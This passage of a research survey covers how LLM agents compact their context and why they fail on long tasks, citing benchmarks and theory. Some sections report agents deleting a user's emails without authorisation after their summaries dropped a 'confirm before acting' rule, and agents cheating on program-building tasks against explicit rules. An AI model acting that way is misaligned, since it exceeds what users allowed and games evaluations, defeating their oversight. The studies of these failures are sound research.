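1. Take three checkpoints of the same model: one from the end of pretraining at 8K, one after context extension to 64K and one after extension to 256K. Search the training data for agent transcripts, since a corpus full of them would blur the distinction between pretraining and later training.
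2. Teach all three the format of tool calls with the same few thousand short demonstrations. Each should fit easily into one window and contain no summaries or notes.
3. Give them identical tools and a fixed budget of 8K tokens, on tasks that need 1, 10, 50 or 200 windows. A program should check the results, and guessing should almost never succeed.
4. Run 256 attempts per task, then train each checkpoint with the same RL and repeat the test. A control group should get RL only on tasks that fit into one window, to measure how much comes from getting better at the tasks themselves.

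If *c* of *n* attempts succeed, the chance that a random group of *k* includes at least one success is

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Two successes in 256 attempts give a pass@32 of 23 percent.

If the checkpoint from the end of pretraining can solve, at least occasionally, nearly every task that it solves after RL, pretraining supplied the ability. If only the extended checkpoints can, the ability came from context extension. If all three checkpoints perform equally well after RL with the same 8K budget, the length reached in context extension doesn't limit an agent that manages its own context.

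Counting solved tasks isn't enough, however, because small improvements in reliability compound. Suppose a model keeps everything vital in 90 percent of compactions, and RL raises this to 99 percent. On tasks with 50 compactions, its success rate rises from 0.5 to 61 percent, but the untrained model would still solve about three quarters of them at least once in 256 attempts. With 200 compactions, the trained model succeeds 13 percent of the time and the untrained one practically never. Someone counting solved tasks would then conclude that RL had created a new ability, although it had only made an existing one more reliable.

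The researchers should therefore also test single compactions. They could stop an attempt just before a compaction, have the untrained and trained models write 64 summaries each, and let the same agent continue from each summary for one more window. If the untrained model's best summaries work as well as the trained model's typical ones, RL has mainly taught the model to write its best summaries more often. If none of the untrained model's summaries work but most of the trained model's do, that would be much stronger evidence of a new skill.

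## Why agents still fail on tasks longer than their window

An agent with good context management can keep working long after its history outgrows the window, but it still fails on many long tasks. It may have lost information it needed, or it may have failed for reasons unrelated to context. A fixed amount of context makes some tasks impossible, but fewer than one might expect.

### What a fixed amount of context can hold

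*PENCIL* (2025) describes a language model that can erase finished reasoning and keep only the result. The paper proves that if a computation takes T steps and S units of memory, some fixed-size transformer can reproduce it with a context proportional to S, however large T is. The model alternates between carrying out a few steps and replacing them with a record of the computation's current state.

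This can save a lot of memory. A program that tries every setting of 40 on/off switches to find the best one needs about a trillion trials, but it has to store only the current setting, the best one so far and its score. If the context can grow only polynomially with the input's length, a model that discards reasoning it no longer needs can solve every problem in PSPACE, a class that limits memory but not time. Under the same limit, a model that keeps all its reasoning can solve only the problems in P, which most researchers believe is a smaller class. As with the proofs about recurrent models, training may not find the necessary weights.

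Other tasks need memory that grows with their length. To check a contract for contradictions in a single reading, an agent has to remember every clause, because a later clause might contradict any of them. If the contract stays on disk, the agent can compare the clauses two at a time instead, which takes little context but many more steps.

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, studied how long a summary has to be if the questions come later. They proved that it needs exactly as many bits as the shortest message that would let another person answer the same questions equally well without asking anything back. Computer scientists have long studied such one-way messages, so their results carry over. For example, take n independent yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be true or false, any one of which may come up. With an error rate of e, the summary needs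 at least

n × (1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)) bits

A summary, like a recurrent model's state, can hold only a limited number of bits, which limits how many facts an agent can recall from it. Recalling 10,000 random yes-or-no facts with 10 percent errors takes at least about 5,300 bits. A summary of 340 tokens could hold that much if every token could be any of 50,000 possibilities, but ordinary prose holds far less per token.

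Models fall well short of this theoretical limit. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service a context that listed 15,000 items and told it that the only later questions would be whether a given item was on the list. Answers based on the resulting summary had an error rate close to that of random guessing. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for this purpose, did much better at the same size. A control experiment confirmed that the information was lost during compaction. Few real tasks require perfect recall of arbitrary lists, but the result shows that the way models write summaries can limit recall more than the length of the summary does.

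An agent could avoid relying on an old summary by writing a new one from the full history for every question. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that condensing 800,000 tokens of history into a 100,000-token summary with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take at least 26 minutes per question. Searching an archive is much cheaper, but the models that Devoto and colleagues tested appear to have searched theirs after only a minority of their compactions.

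### What one summary loses

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much compaction harms an agent's work by inserting one into runs that had succeeded without it. They chose 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts: 79 web research questions, 96 software repairs from SWE-bench and 25 office-style tasks. They cut one successful run of each task after 25, 50 or 75 percent of its steps, and had each of 12 models shorten the history to about 10 percent of its length. The original agent then continued from the summary, with the files as they were at the cut, and had to finish in no more steps than the successful run had taken from that point.

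On average, the agent completed 56.7 percent of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote the best summaries, and the agent completed 68.5 percent of the tasks with them. The average was 74 percent for programming, 43 percent for research and 32 percent for the office tasks, which had the longest histories. The table shows how the results for programming and research depended on where the cut fell. The rows with summaries are averages over the 12 models.

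| Percentage completed | Cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, no history | 26.9 | 15.4 | 7.4 |
| Research, with summary | 52.9 | 42.6 | 34.6 |
| Programming, original files, no history | 48.5 | 35.5 | 15.6 |
| Programming, current files, no history | 66.7 | 58.1 | 71.9 |
| Programming, current files, with summary | 64.0 | 72.7 | 86.1 |

Cutting the history later hurt research tasks because everything the agent had learned was in that history. In programming tasks, more of the work was already in the files, and the agent could continue fairly well without a summary. It completed 86.9 percent of the tasks when it had edited a file before the cut, and 53.0 percent when it had not.

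The drop from 100 to 56.7 percent probably overstates what the summaries lost. More than 90 percent of failed attempts ran out of steps, and some might have succeeded with a few more. Even an agent with its full history may need more steps to repeat a task than it took in one successful run, and Chen and colleagues don't report how agents with full histories did on repeat attempts. The histories were also short. In programming, those cut at 25 percent averaged 2,300 tokens, which left only about 230 for the summary. Because the researchers measured accuracy only at 10 percent retention, it is unclear how much accuracy would improve with longer summaries.

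### When a guess becomes a fact

Summaries can also change the meaning of what they keep. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol list the information needed to continue each task, about 28 items on average, and check whether each summary preserved each item. Across all summaries, 69.1 percent of the items were preserved, 25.3 percent were missing and 5.6 percent were distorted.

One common error was presenting an open question as settled. It occurred in 56.7 percent of the failed attempts that ended early and in 46.0 percent of those that ran out of steps. When a summary left out an important fact, the agent repeated finished work 18 percentage points more often than in other failed attempts. Chen and colleagues give these rates only for failures, so we can't tell how often the same errors were harmless.

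A false fact can enter an agent's summary. In one research question, the agent had to identify a literary critic and then the publisher of an article about the critic's influence. Junk web pages had copied the agent's search terms and labelled them a crossword clue, and Qwen 3.7 Plus then wrote in its summary that the critic's name had seven letters. The critic was Chinua Achebe, whose surname has six. The agent recovered from this error and found the publisher in 17 steps.

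In the same example, another summary made the task easier. After 145 steps and about 700,000 characters, the agent still had no candidate, although two useful search results had appeared early. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary included both and marked them as unconfirmed. The agent then needed three steps to finish, compared with 49 in the original run. Compaction makes a model reread its history, which can uncover something it missed the first time.

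### Dropping text instead of rewriting it

A harness can avoid distortion by never rewriting anything. Nguyen, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *CliffCompaction*, developed a set of fixed rules that need no model. When the context reaches its limit, the harness treats each part of the history as follows:

- It keeps the system prompt, the task description and the most recent turns in full.
- It deletes tool results longer than 500 characters and keeps shorter ones.
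- It reduces each tool call to its name and main arguments, so the agent can repeat the call if necessary.
- It cuts each passage of the agent's reasoning to 300 characters.
- It deletes whatever it had kept from the previous compaction.

No old text survives more than two compactions, apart from the prompt and the task description. Keeping a selection of the original text is wasteful in theory. Tirmazi and colleagues proved that a freely written summary never needs more space than a selection and sometimes needs far less. But selecting text avoids the risk that a summary might restate a guess as a fact.

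The table gives Kimi K2.6's results on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Without compaction, the model scored 59.2 percent at a cost of $0.40 per task.

| Context budget | Score with summaries | Cost per task | Score with CliffCompaction | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32K | 58.4 | $0.24 | 61.4 | $0.24 |
| 16K | 55.5 | $0.26 | 61.4 | $0.19 |
| 8K | 43.0 | $0.60 | 50.0 | $0.25 |

At 16K, the difference between the methods is larger than the variation between runs, but at 32K it is not. On SWE-bench Verified with a 16K budget, Kimi K2.7 scored 71.3 percent with CliffCompaction and 70.3 percent with summaries. It scored 72.8 percent with a method that only dropped the oldest turns, but that method cost more.

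If repeated rewriting does cumulative damage, CliffCompaction's advantage should be largest on the longest tasks. On KernelBench, where an agent tries to speed up programs for graphics chips over 400 steps, the history can exceed a million tokens. Kimi K2.7 made the programs 3.58 times as fast with CliffCompaction and 3.47 times as fast with summaries, at almost the same cost. Repeated rewriting therefore did little harm here, probably because the agent could always reread the program and measure its speed. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test agents trained to write summaries, such as those of Li and colleagues.

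On KernelBench, too, the window itself clearly stopped the agent. Without compaction, 98 percent of Kimi K2.7's runs filled the 256K window before finishing their 200 steps, half of them by about step 99, and the average speedup was only 1.30. With CliffCompaction, the average speedup after 200 steps was 2.23.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found similar resilience in other long tasks, including reproducing research papers and rebuilding programs. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the harness compacted at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens, even though GPT-5.4 compacted at least 15 times per run on average at the lower setting. Saving the full history to a file didn't help. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, did worse with earlier compaction, scoring 0.38 on reproducing papers when the harness compacted at 160,000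 tokens and about 0.60 at 260,000 or more. The study used only three papers and two programs, with two runs per setting, so it could easily have missed small effects.

Salle and colleagues argue that such benchmarks suit compaction because the goal never changes and the agent's progress is saved on disk. This may also explain why their results look so much better than those of Chen and colleagues, whose research agents had no files to rely on and few steps to recover.

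### Instructions that disappear

A user's instructions often exist only in the conversation. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, posted that she had told her OpenClaw assistant to "confirm before acting" and then watched it rapidly delete her inbox. Business Insider reported the incident, which prompted Wang, Zhang and colleagues to test whether compaction can cause such behaviour (*Lost in Context Compaction*, 2026).

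In one experiment, an agent based on gpt-oss-120b was asked to suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told to. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, and the user then sent a message such as "continue" that didn't authorise any deletion. Across 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it did afterwards in 30 of them.

Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the rule. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the rule was missing (37 percent), compared with two of the 25 where it was kept (8 percent). When the user repeated the rule right after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Losing the rule was therefore a major cause of the deletions, but not the only one, since some agents broke the rule even when it was in their context. The experiment doesn't show what happened in Yue's case.

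In a larger set of tests with 15 rules, summaries preserved an average of only 17 percent of the rules. In sessions with many tool calls, retention reached about 90 percent with a 10,000-token history and fell as the history grew to 100,000 tokens. Many of these histories joined separate conversations on similar topics, which may make a rule from an earlier conversation seem less relevant. But no method kept more than 28.6 percent of the 126 rules that Wang and colleagues found in real software requests.

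Newer models also drop rules from their summaries, and later summaries drop more of them. In Salle and colleagues' program-building tasks, agents were told not to copy the original program, use the internet or submit unoriginal work. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the harness's instructions explicitly called for lasting constraints. Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73. These omissions don't explain when agents began to cheat, because cheating started before the first compaction. A benchmark score may not reveal the omissions at all, since an agent can often finish the task without following the rules.

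In 44 real programming sessions in Claude Code, summaries preserved 81 percent of users' instructions. They dropped only 6 percent of instructions about what to build, but 36 percent of those about how to work and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often infer from the code what it is building, but the code doesn't show that a user asked it not to touch a certain folder.

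A fairly simple change to the harness can keep most user rules from being lost in summaries. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read every user message and copy any lasting rule into a list, which the harness added after each summary. The list preserved over 90 percent of the rules. In a test with two possible actions, compliance with the rule rose from about 54 percent to between 93 and 96 percent. A harness could also keep all user messages word for word, since they would take up little space in most agent sessions. Neither approach requires training the agent, so these losses reflect how harnesses handle instructions more than any limit set in pretraining.

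### Failures that context doesn't explain

An agent can fail at a long task even if it never loses any information, because small error rates compound. If each step succeeds with probability p and one mistake ruins the task, the agent has a 50 percent chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is 69 steps if p is 99 percent and 693 if p is 99.9 percent.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested long-term reliability by having an agent run a simulated vending machine. Each job is simple, but performance often deteriorated over time, and the study found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the context window filled up. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that the agent fails as soon as it starts to lose old messages. But context could still have contributed, because accuracy can fall long before a window is full, and lost information may matter only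 much later. *AutoVend* (2026) also notes that it is hard to tell from a business's final results why an agent succeeded or failed.

An agent's own mistakes are another possible cause. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) gave models the plan and all the knowledge they needed, so they only had to carry out the steps. Models were more likely to make a mistake when their context contained earlier mistakes, and context length didn't fully explain the decline in accuracy. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning before each answer reduced it.

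Suppose a model makes a mistake on 1 percent of steps until its first mistake, and on 5 percent after that. In 1,000 steps, it will make about 46 mistakes, compared with 10 if the rate had stayed at 1 percent. This resembles context rot, but the remedies differ. A larger window would keep the mistakes in context. Compaction could remove them, unless the summary records a wrong conclusion as fact and leaves out the evidence that it is wrong.

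Removing old text seems to help weaker models. *ACON* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for tasks that an agent completed with its full history but failed with a compressed one. A model then compared the two contexts and used the comparison to improve the instructions for writing summaries. With the improved instructions, GPT-4.1 kept its accuracy with a shorter context, and smaller models improved by 20 to 46 percent on three sets of tasks. Old text was evidently distracting the smaller models, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of their own earlier mistakes from that of irrelevant material.

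An agent with an accurate record of events may still be wrong about the current situation. If it read at step 20 that a microwave was open and closed it at step 60, its history contains both facts, but only the second still holds. In *Beyond Memory*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents maintain an explicit description of the current situation, what they still had to find out and what they still had to do. A second component checked every update for internal contradictions and for conflicts with the evidence.

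Their system also detects when an agent is busy but getting nowhere. It calculates a score from recent steps:

health = 1 − P × max(S, R)

P is the share of open problems that stayed open throughout, S is the share of steps without progress, and R measures how often the same situation recurred. The system calculates a score from these values separately for missing information and for unfinished actions, and uses the lower score. If 80 percent of the problems stayed open and 90 percent of the steps made no progress, the score is at most 0.28. When the score falls below a threshold, the system blocks the repeated action or directs the agent back to its current problem.

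This approach scored higher overall than the other methods on all four benchmarks with each of three models. The benchmarks covered household tasks, office-style work, and diagnosing technical faults and illnesses. The largest relative gains over the best alternative were 23 percent on the household tasks and 38 percent on fault diagnosis. Luo and colleagues report that performance depended on both the consistency checks and the recovery step, so better records alone don't explain the whole improvement. The checks also require extra computation, which may explain part of the improvement.
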